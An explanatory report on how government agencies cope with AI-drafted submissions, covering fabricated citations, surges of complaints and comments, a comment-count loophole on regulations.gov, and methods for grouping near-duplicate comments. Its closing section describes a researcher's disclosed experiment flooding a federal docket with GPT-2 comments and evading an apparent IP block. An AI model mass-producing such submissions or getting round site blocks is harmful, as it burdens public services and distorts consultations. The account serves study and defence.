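# How government agencies handle AI-drafted applications, filings and public comments

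## What agencies receive and what they owe the people who file

An AI-drafted submission is a document sent to a government agency and written wholly or largely by a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It can be a permit application, an appeal, a patent filing or a comment on a proposed regulation, and it can be accurate or full of mistakes. Permitting offices, regulators, patent offices and rulemaking bodies now receive many such submissions. The Planning Advisory Service's *Guidelines for AI Platforms Generating Planning Representations* reports that English councils are receiving more AI-generated responses to planning proposals, and that some are far too long and contain fabricated policy or case law.

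How an agency can handle a doubtful document depends on what the sender is asking for. Applicants, parties to a dispute and members of the public commenting on a proposal have quite different claims on the agency's time.

### Applications, disputes and comments

People file applications, often through an agent, to get a benefit or permission such as a licence, a patent or the right to build, and the agency has to decide. In England, under the government guidance *Determining a planning application*, a local planning authority (usually the council) has 8 weeks to decide most applications and 13 weeks for major developments, starting when it accepts the application as valid. If it misses the limit and the applicant has not agreed to more time, the applicant can appeal to the Secretary of State. An applicant who has not appealed generally gets the fee back after 16 weeks, or 26 for a major development.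 A council that refuses permission must give its full reasons and name every relevant policy. An officer therefore cannot set aside a valid application just because it is padded and careless.

An applicant who files wrong information risks refusal and delay. Mid Devon District Council's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Planning Submissions* holds the applicant, the agent or the relevant professional responsible for everything submitted, and the RICS Land Journal, a surveyors' magazine, notes that software providers are not legally liable for inaccurate output. But if the planning officer misses the error and grants permission, the neighbours have to live with the building. Competitors likewise have to pay for a licence, design around the patent or challenge it when a patent is wrongly granted.

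Filings in a dispute ask a decision-maker to overturn or block something. For example, a refused applicant appeals, a losing bidder protests the award of a government contract, or a rival company opposes a patent. The filer usually needs a direct stake, though anyone may oppose a European patent in the nine months after its grant. The body that hears the dispute must consider and rule on both sides' arguments. Using AI does not disqualify a filer. The Planning Inspectorate, for example, accepts AI-assisted material in its appeals, applications and examinations if the sender follows its guidance, *Use of artificial intelligence in casework evidence*. Much of the cost of an error falls on the opponent, who may have to pay someone to search for an invented precedent and then explain that it does not exist. In the United States, a timely bid protest also generally halts the contract until the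 decision.

Nearly anyone can submit a public comment. The commenter is not asking for an individual decision, and the agency must consider the comment but does not have to agree with it. Commenters who make a false claim bear very little of the harm it causes. Staff spend time on the claim, and if it ends up in the decision, it harms everyone the decision binds.

### How notice-and-comment rulemaking works

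In the United States, agencies receive such comments mainly through notice-and-comment rulemaking, the procedure by which federal agencies turn broad statutes into binding rules. Section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act, which appears in full in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, sets the basic requirements. The Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013) describes the practice.

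1. The agency publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The notice must cite the agency's legal authority and give either the terms of the rule or a description of the issues.
2. Anyone may then send written data, views or arguments, usually for 30 to 60 days and sometimes for 180 or more. They go into the docket, the official file of the proceeding. Agencies may read late comments but generally have no obligation to.
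3. The agency considers the relevant material. It may drop the proposal, keep it or change it. A major change can call for a supplementary proposal, while a change that grows logically out of the original can go straight into the final rule.
4. The agency publishes the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose, in which it answers the major criticisms.
5. The rule takes effect, as a general matter no sooner than 30 days after publication, or 60 days for major rules. Congress can disapprove it and people whom it affects can challenge it in court.

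Agencies can issue some rules without notice and comment, including interpretive rules, rules about internal agency procedures, and rules for which the agency has "good cause" to skip the process, such as an emergency.

Section 553 refers only to considering the relevant matter, but courts have interpreted it to require agencies to answer every significant comment, meaning one that raises a point which, if true, could change the rule. A comment that cites a fabricated study can therefore look significant until someone discovers that the study doesn't exist. For example, a comment might cite a study in which a proposed exposure limit doubled the accident rate. If the study were real, the agency would have to address it.

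The Office of the Federal Register states that an agency may not base a final rule on how many comments favour it, so ten thousand rewordings of one argument should weigh the same as one. In practice, numbers can matter. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reviews research by Yackee and colleagues, who found that agencies respond to the number of comments as well as to their content. It also cites Love's study of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agency references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. A commenter can therefore count on an answer, but not on a change to the rule. Data and sources improve the odds of a change. In a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, which the paper also reviews, respondents valued comments with data and technical recommendations. This gives writers with no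 data a reason to want citations, and a language model will supply them on request.

### Planning consultation in the UK and Australia

The government guidance *Consultation and pre-decision matters* lets anyone respond to a planning application in England, including national interest groups with no local connection, just as anyone can comment on a proposed rule in the US. The consultation period is normally 21 days. The council considers the responses before it decides the application. It does not publish a reply to each serious point, which a US agency must do in rulemaking. The council has to explain a refusal in full, but its decision notice need not give reasons for an approval.

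The number of comments counts for little here too. Local opposition is not a ground for refusal unless it rests on valid planning reasons, which include traffic and design but not the effect on a neighbour's house price. Councils also consult on local plans, which set the policies for a whole area and so are closer to a US rule. Before a council sends its plan for independent examination, it must publish the plan and invite representations. The government supplies a *Model representation form and guidance note for use at plan publication stage* for this purpose.

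Australia leaves planning law to its states and territories, so notice periods and rights vary. The sharpest contrast with England is in the appeal rights of objectors who lose. An English neighbour cannot appeal on the merits and can only ask a court whether the council acted lawfully. Victoria has long allowed many objectors to challenge a permit at a tribunal, while New South Wales limits objectors' merits appeals to a class of high-impact projects. Where objectors can appeal on the merits, an AI-drafted objection can become a filing in an appeal, which the permit holder then has to answer.

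### Why a language model cites sources that do not exist

A language model writes by computing a probability for every possible next word or word fragment based on the text so far, selecting one, adding it and repeating the process. Training makes plausible text more probable, and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives this as the most basic cause of false output, because the most likely continuation is still fluent and confident when the training data hold no answer. Models are especially likely to produce false references because the form of a reference (surnames, year, title, journal, volume) is highly regular and easy to reproduce, while its details are arbitrary.

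Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the argument a mathematical form. They compare writing a statement with the easier task of judging whether a statement is valid, and prove that for a model fresh from its first stage of training

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ.

The misclassification rate measures how badly the model's probabilities separate valid statements from errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of plausible statements that are valid and erroneous, and δ measures how poorly calibrated the model is. For arbitrary facts, wrong answers far outnumber right ones and calibration is normally good, so the last two terms are close to zero. The model is then likely to make errors on facts that its training text rarely mentions. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, the model should get at least 20% of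 birthdays wrong. Details of an obscure article, such as its volume number, are much like birthdays because no one can work them out from the subject matter.

Later training could teach a model to answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because they give a point for a correct answer and nothing for admitting ignorance, so guessing can only help the score. When they asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, they got three different titles, all wrong. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, stresses that such errors can occur without any intent to deceive. The person who files the text may not intend to deceive either.

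How often models fabricate references depends heavily on the model and the task. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models without web search to supply it. Depending on the model, between 10.2% and 98.4% of responses named a paper that the researchers could not find in any of four indexes. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate and refused about half the time. The combined rate for the five models released in 2026 was 35.3%. The conditions were harsh, since the prompt required a full reference and 50 of the 69 passages had been published with a fabricated one.

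The results for statutes are very different. *NitiBench+* (2026) tested 33 models on questions of Thai law and checked the sections they cited against the statute book. Without a search tool, Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of the 6,157 sections it cited and Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940, while one small open model invented 53%. With a search tool, all 13 proprietary models invented few or none. Newer models explain part of the gap between the two studies. The material probably explains another part, because a national code is limited and lawyers quote it constantly, while the biomedical literature includes a great many papers that hardly anyone mentions.

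Search helps less if the model cites pages that it did not retrieve. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) found that 3% to 13% of the web addresses cited by ten search-equipped systems from 2024 and 2025 had probably never existed. An agency cannot see which model a filer used or whether the model searched the web, so it cannot assume that a citation in an AI-drafted document is fabricated or that the latest models have solved the problem.

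### Cheap drafting, expensive checking

Before language models, a long and legally literate submission took either days of work or a lawyer. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, observe that many services never set firm limits on the number or length of submissions because the difficulty of writing them already limited both. Comments on US rules have mostly been short. Tran and colleagues collected 13,698 comments on federal AI policy and set aside 10,452 as too brief to hold much substance. Individuals had sent about four-fifths of those. Language models make submissions easier to write, which removes the practical limit on both their number and their length.

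AI drafting helps people who have sound claims but cannot write in the formal style agencies expect. The difficulty of drafting used to keep them out, and Schmitz and colleagues note that such barriers are hardest on poorer and less digitally literate people.

AI has sped up drafting more than checking. An official can confirm a real source by finding it once, but has to look everywhere a source might plausibly be before concluding that it does not exist. Topaz and colleagues searched four indexes for every title and reviewed the near matches by hand. Officials must also read the sources that do exist to see whether they support the claims. If each reference takes an illustrative ten minutes to check, an objection with twelve references takes up two hours of a planning officer's day, while the sender may have spent five minutes on it. Length adds to the burden, and Mid Devon District Council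 warns that verbose AI-generated content may delay decisions. The Planning Advisory Service recommends 800 to 1,000 words for a representation on an application.

Ordinary expert reading is a poor substitute for deliberately checking citations. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) cites a scan by the detection company GPTZero of 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. GPTZero confirmed 100 fabricated citations in more than fifty papers, each of which had passed review by three to five referees. Referees seldom look up every reference, so the scan is little evidence of how well a proper check would have worked.

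Much of the checking could happen before anyone files. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests web links, the share of dead links in their answers fell from 4.9–16.0% to under 1%. But the sender saves nothing by running such a check if the agency will do it anyway.

Agencies can use AI to read AI-drafted submissions, but Tara Aida warns in *Ticking the Boxes* that an agency could then produce detailed individual replies to comments that none of its staff had properly read. On Aida's account, Section 553 treats written answers as evidence that officials have engaged with criticism, and those answers stop being good evidence once they take no effort to write.

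### Four properties that people confuse

People who complain about "AI comments" or "fake comments" tend to confuse four things that can each occur without the others: text written with AI, text that is false, text sent under another person's name, and text sent in bulk.

A householder may describe the flooding on her street to a chatbot, have it write her objection in planning terms, correct the draft and sign it. Her submission is AI-drafted but has no other fault. Highland Council, in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, tells applicants in Scotland that using AI does not change the weight given to an application.

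People misquoted policies and garbled references long before chatbots, and Topaz and colleagues note that reference errors are common even in peer-reviewed journals. Searching an index can expose a fabricated reference, which points to a study, case, quotation or authority that does not exist. If the source is real but the writer misdescribed it, someone has to read the source to find the error.

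The Living Library's *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments*, a summary of a report by Steven Balla and colleagues, distinguishes mass, misattributed and computer-generated comments in US rulemaking. A comment filed under a neighbour's name is misattributed even if a person wrote it and its content is accurate. The best-known American case of false attribution, the Federal Communications Commission's 2017 docket on net neutrality, came five years before ChatGPT. If fifty thousand union members send the same letter at their union's request, that is a mass comment campaign, and every signature may be genuine.

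The four can also occur together. One organiser could have a model write ten thousand varied letters based on a single invented study and sign them with names from a marketing list. An agency that looked up the study would find that it does not exist, but would still not know whether the people named had agreed to the use of their names. It could find out by writing to them, but that would not show who wrote the letters or whether a model did.

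## Measuring whether AI has increased the load

Officials in many countries believe AI is adding to their work, though this is hard to show at a particular agency. Most agencies count the submissions they receive, but a count can rise for many reasons unrelated to AI. It can also stay flat while the work doubles, if submissions get longer.

### Agentic flooding

Chris Schmitz, a doctoral student in Berlin, coined the term "agentic flooding", according to Computer Weekly. Schmitz and colleagues define it as a surge in the volume or complexity of requests to a government service, caused by AI agents and large enough to strain the service substantially. The definition covers software that finds, fills in and files a form on its own, and also an ordinary chatbot that drafts a letter for someone to paste into an email.

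Quantitative flooding means that an agency gets more requests, and qualitative flooding means that each request takes more work. A remedy for one may not help with the other. For example, a cap of two requests per person does not help an agency that receives a single 200-page letter.

Research on administrative burden gives reason to expect a flood of filings. The burden is the work of learning the rules, filling in forms and gathering documents, along with the stress of dealing with the state. If people file when the expected benefit outweighs this burden, then making filing easier should lead more people to file. Earlier technology had this effect. After Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, reports rose by 33%. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) describes the old difficulty of filing as rationing through friction, so part of any increase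 may be existing demand that the difficulty had held back.

### The 84 cases

Schmitz and colleagues looked for flooding in 12 countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan and Brazil, across 13 areas of government such as tax, immigration and public participation. For each pairing of country and area, they used a language model with web search to propose services where AI might be raising demand, which produced 2,288 candidates. They used further model runs to gather evidence on most of the candidates and recommend which to keep, and a human reviewer made the final decisions. This left 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions, fewer than 4% of the candidates.

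Each case had to pass three tests:

1. There is a specific and plausible way in which AI makes the service cheaper to use, for example by writing a complaint that people can file online.
2. Official statements, official actions or another high-quality source show a change in demand that fits this mechanism. A rising line in the volume data is not enough by itself.
3. A government source or a reputable outside source, such as an established newspaper or a peer-reviewed study, attributes the change to AI use by the public.

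The third test ruled out the most candidates.

Government officials blamed AI in 58 of the 84 cases (69%), and only outside sources did so in the other 26. In 87% of cases, a language model wrote legally sophisticated prose and a person handled the rest of the process. The researchers found no clear signs of AI agents using government websites on their own. They classed 50 cases (60%) as showing more requests and 76 (90%) as showing more complex ones, with 42 in both groups. That leaves 34 cases with more complex requests but no recorded rise in their number, which an agency could have missed if it tracked only the number of requests.

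Courts and legal services supplied the most cases (19), followed by complaints to regulators (10) and benefits (9). Most filers appeared to be acting in good faith, though a few cases involved organised campaigns, such as mass challenges to voters' registrations. The German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, are among the more serious examples. Some of these courts attribute a 55% rise in cases in 2025 largely to AI-generated claims, and some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. The researchers judge the overall strain so far to be moderate, and modest compared with the strain from earlier mass comment campaigns.

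### Why the cases cannot show causation

Schmitz and colleagues state that their data support no causal or quantitative claim about AI's effect. They included a case only if someone had already blamed AI, so the 69% figure describes who did the blaming and does not measure how often AI was responsible. They also collected only positive examples, so they cannot compare the 84 with services where chatbots were just as useful but demand stayed flat.

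The volume data are also thin, with yearly figures for only 25 of the cases. The paper plots 12 of these series from 2018 to 2025, and only some of the surges begin around the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, while others were already under way. Even when a surge coincides with the arrival of AI tools, the timing would not prove that AI caused it. Computer Weekly reports that UK benefit appeals have risen by more than 60% since the first AI tools for benefit claims appeared in 2022, but appeals also rise when a department refuses more claims.

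The results probably overrepresent long text, because officials notice AI by how a document is written. Longwall's *How AI is slowing down the planning system* describes a planning appeal in Wiltshire in which the inspector suspected an objector of using AI because the document was detailed and broad in scope, cited appeal decisions and case law at length, and had unusual layout and phrasing. An AI agent that completes a short online form leaves no such traces, so officials are less likely to attribute a rise in completed forms to AI.

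Schmitz and colleagues defend their dataset by arguing that, if AI were not the cause, many kinds of source across many countries and services would have had to blame it wrongly and independently. This is a fairly good argument about complexity, because officials can see for themselves that a letter is long and strangely argued. It is weaker about the number of requests, because officials in different countries read similar news stories about AI, so their judgements are not fully independent, and AI is a convenient thing to blame for a backlog. The 84 cases are decent evidence that AI-drafted text has made requests harder to process in many places, but they don't show how much extra demand AI has brought to any agency.

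Research on the submissions themselves can provide better evidence. Schmitz and colleagues cite work by Shah and Levy on US federal courts, where filings are public. Shah and Levy found a "dramatic increase" since 2022 in both the share and the average length of cases brought by people without lawyers, but AI is only the presumed cause.

### Complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

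The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is a US regulator that forwards complaints about financial companies to those companies for a response. Chen (2026), in *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold*, reports a fivefold increase by September 2026 and attributes it to ordinary people filing with AI's help. Chen does not give a starting year, but readers can work one out from the Bureau's own totals. The 2022 total comes from the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2023) and the rest from the 2026 edition.

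| Year | Complaints received | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 352,400 | |
| 2021 | 994,000 | +182% over two years |
| 2022 | 1,287,000 | +29% |
| 2023 | 1,657,600 | +29% |
| 2024 | 3,187,900 | +92% |
| 2025 | 6,635,400 | +108% |

The 2025 total is 5.2 times the 2022 total, so "fivefold" is accurate for the years since ChatGPT appeared. The multiple is almost 19 when counted from 2019 and 4 when counted from 2023. Mondaq reports a nearly sevenfold rise in monthly complaints about credit reporting by comparing January 2023 with October 2025, the peak month.

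The timing fits the AI explanation only loosely. Complaints almost tripled between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. In 2023, ChatGPT's first full year, they grew at the same rate as the year before, and growth then accelerated in 2024. People gradually taking up better tools could explain that acceleration, but so could any other change that began around then.

One person can also generate several complaints. In 2025, 88% of complaints, about 5.8 million, concerned credit or consumer reports, the records that lenders and landlords consult. A person with one mistake on a credit report may have a grievance against the lender that supplied the information and against each of the three national credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) explains that since April 2017 people have been able to name up to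 four companies in one session, and that the CFPB sends a separate complaint to each, so one mistake can add four complaints to the total. This part of the form did not change between 2019 and 2025, but the CFPB has seen the number of complaints per session rise.

The Bureau gives several other reasons for the growth. More people are using the process, and more of them come back. Credit repair organisations, which charge customers to improve their credit records, file complaints as part of their business, and social media influencers encourage followers to complain. The Bureau mentions language models and AI agents as a further complication. PYMNTS's *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge* reports a Bureau statement, which it dates to 24 June 2026, that again lists AI tools beside credit repair firms, influencers and new businesses that dispute accurate information to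 raise credit scores. The Bureau does not estimate the share due to any of them.

Such an estimate might not have a clear meaning, because the causes overlap. A credit repair firm can use a language model to write its disputes, and an influencer can share a prompt. The firm might have sent far fewer complaints without the model, but the customer might never have complained if the firm hadn't been involved.

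The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, attributes 95% to 98% of credit-reporting complaints to credit repair organisations, which it says rely heavily on bots. Companies' reports to the Bureau give this little support. In 2025 companies returned about 63,200 complaints, roughly 1% of those they received, because of an unauthorised third party, and another 469,800, or 8%, for suspected fraud. A single credit bureau made more than 90% of the fraud returns, so that figure may largely reflect one company's policy. Companies can't detect every hidden intermediary, and some credit repair firms act with the customer's permission. The real share from these firms is therefore probably well above 1%, but it would take much better evidence to support the Chamber's estimate.

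The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group quoted by PYMNTS, instead attributes the same complaint totals to mistakes and other real problems with credit reports. American Banker's *CFPB complaints skyrocket amid efforts to defund, cut staff* also cites heavy news coverage of the Bureau and economic uncertainty as causes. The Bureau recorded a spike in complaints about bank accounts in early 2025, after it announced several enforcement matters.

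Complaint outcomes could help decide between these views. The three credit bureaus closed more than 1.3 million complaints with non-monetary relief, such as a correction to a report, in 2024, and 2.1 million in 2025. If nearly all the new complaints had been baseless, 800,000 more would have been unlikely to succeed. However, the CFPB found that companies had been using this category in different ways, and a credit bureau facing millions of disputes may delete an accurate entry because that is cheaper than defending it. AI has probably contributed to the growth in complaints since 2024, but the CFPB's figures don't support Chen's claim that it was the driving force.

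### Freedom-of-information requests

The Australian government has considered bringing back fees for federal freedom-of-information requests, citing a wave of AI-generated ones. Opposition politicians attacked the plan as undemocratic. Schmitz and colleagues class this case as a rise in the number of requests but give no counts for it. The government's claim deserves some caution because a government that wants to charge for requests has a reason to stress the burden. Testing the claim would require knowing how many requests each department received before and after chatbots became common, how many came from the same few applicants, and how many hours they took.

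Transport for London received a record 4,769 requests in 2025–26, according to a Guardian report summarised by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026). That is only 5% above the earlier peak.

The content of requests may have changed more than their number. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's information regulator, describes AI-generated requests as typically long and repetitive, sometimes with irrelevant commentary, mistaken demands or invented information, so staff struggle to work out what the person wants. An association of local government lawyers reports that most complaints have grown to ten times their former length, with the longest known one at about 200 pages. A senior caseworker for a member of Parliament estimates that about half of the emails her office receives involve AI to some degree. These figures are estimates, and nobody has published the word counts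 behind them. They do match the 84 cases, in which complexity rose more often than volume.

### Planning objections in England

Longwall reports that a single resident sent more than 500 emails objecting to one application for new homes in the Midlands, apparently using AI to write them. They included a 160-page "report", full of errors and irrelevant material, attacking the applicant's 35-page transport statement. A council needs to count objectors to judge local opinion, but it also needs to count emails to measure workload, because the planning officer has to read and record each one.

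Another objector, responding to a scheme for 160 homes, accidentally sent the council an entire ChatGPT conversation, which shows how the objection grew. The resident described some concerns, and ChatGPT turned them into a letter that linked them to planning policy. When the resident asked whether there was anything else to add, it listed further grounds, including heritage, flooding, the area's identity and the combined effect of new building. The resident had apparently not worried about any of these before. The officer may have to look into each new issue. Some of the additions might be right, though, since a resident may not know that flood risk is a valid ground for objecting.

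Dedicated services make objecting easier. *What impact is AI having on planning systems?* (Duck, 2026) describes Objector, a platform launched at the end of 2025 that produces policy-based objection letters for £45. Duck also cites Paul Smith, managing director of the Strategic Land Group, who claims that individual schemes can now attract thousands of lengthy objections built on similar templates. Smith works in development, and developers benefit if people take objections less seriously. Neither Duck nor Longwall compares objection numbers across years or across a sample of councils. Residents' groups circulated template letters long before ChatGPT, so a large number of similar objections is not by itself evidence of AI use. Councils could check old files to see whether objections to comparable schemes have become longer or more numerous.

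### How the count on regulations.gov went wrong

The published count of comments can be badly wrong even when no AI is involved. More than 200 US agencies collect comments on proposed rules through regulations.gov, which the General Services Administration (GSA) runs. Until September 2026, anyone attaching a file to a comment had to say whether the file contained comments from more than one person or entity. If they said yes, they were asked how many and could enter any number from 1 to 999,999. The site then added that number to the docket's public total of comments received.

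The question was sensible, since a campaign group might send thousands of signed letters in one file, but nobody checked the answer before it was added to the total. Marcum and Haddad tested the form on a Bureau of Land Management docket, and the count went from 310 to over a million by the next day (*GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, 2026).

The flaw affected the comment count for the Office of Management and Budget's proposed changes to the federal grant rules. Reporters cited 500,000 comments as a sign of public interest. The site showed 496,606 comments received, but the docket held 164,654 posted comments. That is still a very large response, but only about a third of the number reported.

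Marcum and Haddad worked out when GSA fixed the problem by comparing archived copies of the code that generates the comment form. GSA removed the question on 4 September 2026, and on 10 September it relabelled the total as the number of comment submissions received, including unpublished ones. It did not correct the old counts, so the test docket still shows 1,037,743 submissions received and 4,477 posted.

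Marcum and Haddad also checked a random sample of 300 proposed rules whose comment periods had closed between January 2025 and early September 2026. For most of them, the number of comments received was close to the number posted. But a technical safety order for a single model of aircraft, a type of document that usually draws a handful of comments, showed 656,575 received and 4 posted. A Copyright Office rule about paying royalties showed 91,510 received and none posted. They cannot prove that anyone inflated these totals, but they can't think of another explanation.

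A gap between the number of comments received and the number posted can also have a harmless explanation. The Environmental Protection Agency often posts one letter to represent thousands of identical ones. For its recent rule on which waters federal law protects, the agency received 121,798 comments and posted 2,095, and 47 of the posted records each represent a mass campaign. An analyst who compared the received total for one docket with the posted total for another could find a surge, or miss one, only because of how the agencies keep their files.

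Long-term growth also makes before-and-after comparisons harder. Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, calculated that published comments on rulemaking dockets averaged about 46,000 a year from 2000 to 2007, 279,000 a year from 2008 to 2015 and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025. Language models did not cause the first, sixfold increase, and seven of the ten years in the last period came before or during 2022, when ChatGPT was released. A few dockets also attract most of the comments, so one controversial rule can substantially raise a year's total. If an agency compares 2021 with 2026, the difference may only reflect which year had the more controversial rules.

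### What an agency should log

The work that submissions create is the product of three quantities:

staff hours = number of filers × submissions per filer × hours per submission.

A headline count combines the first two quantities and leaves out the third. If an office receives 5% more requests and each takes twice as long to answer, its workload rises by 110%, but its published statistics show a rise of 5%. In the Midlands case, the first quantity was one and the second was over 500, so a rule limiting the length of emails would have missed the main problem.

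Six measures would let an agency see which quantity has changed and begin to separate AI from other causes.

| Measure | What to record | How it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Count | Submissions received, with group submissions and the people they claim to represent kept separate | Stops an unchecked claim from entering the total |
| Length | Words in the text and pages of attachments | A rise across unrelated subjects points to AI more than to one local dispute |
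| Issues per submission | Distinct points that staff have to consider | Separates repetition from added substance |
| Repeat filers | Submissions per person, and per firm or campaign acting for others | Separates a broad rise from a few prolific senders |
| Staff hours | Time spent on a random sample, split between reading, checking and replying | Shows whether the change strains the service |
| Success rate | Share of requests granted or complaints upheld; for comments, the share that raise a new significant point | Helps to separate unmet need from weak filings |

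Agencies that have kept old submissions can count the words in files from 2018 onwards, which gives them several years of data from before ChatGPT. Staff hours are harder to reconstruct, so it makes sense for agencies to start sampling them before changing any forms or fees.

None of the six measures identifies AI by itself, so an agency needs a comparison. Suppose a benefits office finds that appeals by free-text letter rose 60% over three years, while appeals on a short tick-box form rose 45%. Stricter decisions or a worse economy should affect both groups, so the difference of 15 percentage points is a rough first estimate of the increase specific to free text, where chatbots help most. The estimate will be too low if people also use AI for the tick-box form, and misleading if the two groups bring different kinds of case. The office could also add a voluntary question about AI use, making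 clear that the answer will not affect the outcome, or survey a sample of filers. As next steps for research, Schmitz and colleagues suggest surveys and data on how people use AI agents. Detection software can also estimate how much of the text is AI-written, but it makes errors.

The success rate of appeals can fall while the number of successful appeals rises. If 1,000 appeals succeed 40% of the time one year and 1,500 succeed 36% of the time the next, successful appeals have risen from 400 to 540, though managers who look only at the rate may conclude that AI is producing junk. If 1,000 of the second year's appeals succeeded at the old rate, the other 500 succeeded 28% of the time. Those 500 were weaker on average, but they included 140 from people who were entitled to a different decision and might not otherwise have appealed.

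## Grouping similar submissions and detecting AI-written text

Staff can read most dockets in full, but a few are far too large. Yang and Callan report in *Near-Duplicate Detection for eRulemaking* that the US Department of Agriculture sorted more than 250,000 comments on its national organic standard by hand in the late 1990s. Caputo (2026) notes in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that the recent revision of the air-quality standard for fine particles involved 700,000 comments. Marcum and Paine find that dockets with thousands of comments, once rare, are becoming more common.

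Agencies already have software that groups comments with similar text, so staff can deal with a repeated point once. Software that tries to detect AI-written text is a newer idea for them. Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that some agencies are considering systems to screen out comments that AI may have generated.

### Matching by text and by meaning

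Suppose an agency proposes a higher fee for harbour moorings, and a boating club asks its members to object. Ana sends the club's template, Ben adds a word to it, and Cleo asks a chatbot to reword it.

| Sender | Comment | Identical to Ana's? | Three-word sequences shared with Ana's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | The proposed fee will force small boat owners to give up their moorings. | | |
| Ben | The proposed fee will force many small boat owners to give up their moorings. | No | 9 of 14 |
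| Cleo | At this price, people with modest vessels could no longer afford a berth. | No | 0 of 22 |

Exact matching groups only comments whose text is identical. The software usually turns each comment into a short code, called a hash, and looks for codes that occur more than once. A single extra word gives a comment a different hash, so exact matching doesn't group it with otherwise identical comments.

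Near-duplicate matching can identify similar comments despite small edits. The software cuts each comment into overlapping sequences of words, such as "the proposed fee" and "proposed fee will". It then scores each pair of comments by dividing the number of sequences they share by the total number of distinct sequences in the two comments. Ana's and Ben's comments score 9/14, or 0.64, so a threshold of 0.5 would group them. Cleo's comment scores zero against both.

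Comparing every pair would take too long, since 100,000 comments make about 5 billion pairs. A method called MinHash avoids this. It applies a scrambling function to every sequence in a comment, turning each into a number, and keeps only the smallest number. The chance that two comments have the same smallest number equals their similarity score. Repeating this with 100 different functions gives each comment 100 numbers, and Ana's and Ben's comments should match on about 64 of them. The software can use these numbers to look up likely matches without comparing the full texts. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) used MinHash to group campaign letters in a collection of 42.3 million comments on US federal rules.

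Clustering by meaning can catch Cleo's comment. A language model converts each comment into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. "Modest vessels" and "small boats" share no words but should get similar embeddings, as should "berth" and "moorings".

Clustering comments by meaning worked on a large campaign well before ChatGPT. In HackerNoon's *More than a million pro-repeal net neutrality comments were likely faked*, Jeff Kao analysed the Federal Communications Commission's 2017 net neutrality docket and found 1.3 million comments that a program had apparently built by swapping synonyms into a template. Ordinary text matching struggled to pick them out. Weiss, in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*, describes one such sentence with eight parts and three interchangeable phrases for each, which gives 3⁸, or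 6,561, versions. Once Kao had a cluster, he could line up the comments and see the template. A language model can also change the order of the argument and the examples, so there may be no template to find.

### Where clustering by meaning goes wrong

If Ben had inserted "not" after "will" instead of adding "many", his comment would have supported the fee but still shared 9 of 14 sequences with Ana's. Embeddings don't reliably separate opposing comments either, because both are about the same fee. Spangher and colleagues used a language model to judge whether matched claims agreed or conflicted.

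They also tested how well embeddings could link points in comments to the parts of a rule or the agency responses that dealt with them, which is harder than finding reworded templates. They scored each method from 0 to 1, penalising both missed and wrong matches. Embeddings alone scored 0.49, and adding a model that processes both texts together raised the score to 0.69. They then had a language model check the likely matches.

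An agency has to decide how similar two comments must be to be grouped together. If the setting is too strict, Cleo's comment is left ungrouped and staff read the club's argument repeatedly. If it is too loose, the group may include a comment from a harbour engineer who makes the same complaint about cost but adds that emptier moorings would let the channel silt up. The silting point could be significant, in which case the agency would have to respond to it. Splitting comments into separate claims before grouping them would reduce the risk of missing it. The engineer's complaint about cost would be grouped with Ana's, and staff would still see the point about silt.

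Grouping similar comments reveals little about who wrote them. A thousand boat owners may object to the same fee for the same reason without a club organizing them. An agency has reason to answer their shared argument once, but it would need other evidence, such as filing times or a common sender, to show that one person produced all the comments.

Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking* warned in 2023 that varied AI wording would make comments harder for agencies' tools to group and more expensive to analyze. Simple rewordings are less of a concern now that embeddings have improved. The warning still applies when a campaign uses a model to write a different argument for each member, because staff then have many real points to consider, whether a person or a model thought of them.

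### The Idaho experiment

In October 2019 Weiss tested whether a federal comment site would accept machine-written comments in bulk, and whether people could recognise them. The site was collecting comments on Idaho's request to change Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Weiss trained the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on 18,896 comments about similar requests from other states. He then read 2,082 of its outputs and kept 1,001 that were coherent and relevant.

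A program submitted all 1,001 comments in just over four days, and they made up 55.3% of the 1,810 on the docket. The site appeared to block Weiss's computer after 897 submissions, but the program continued from other internet addresses. When the comment period closed, Weiss told the agency which comments were his and withdrew them.

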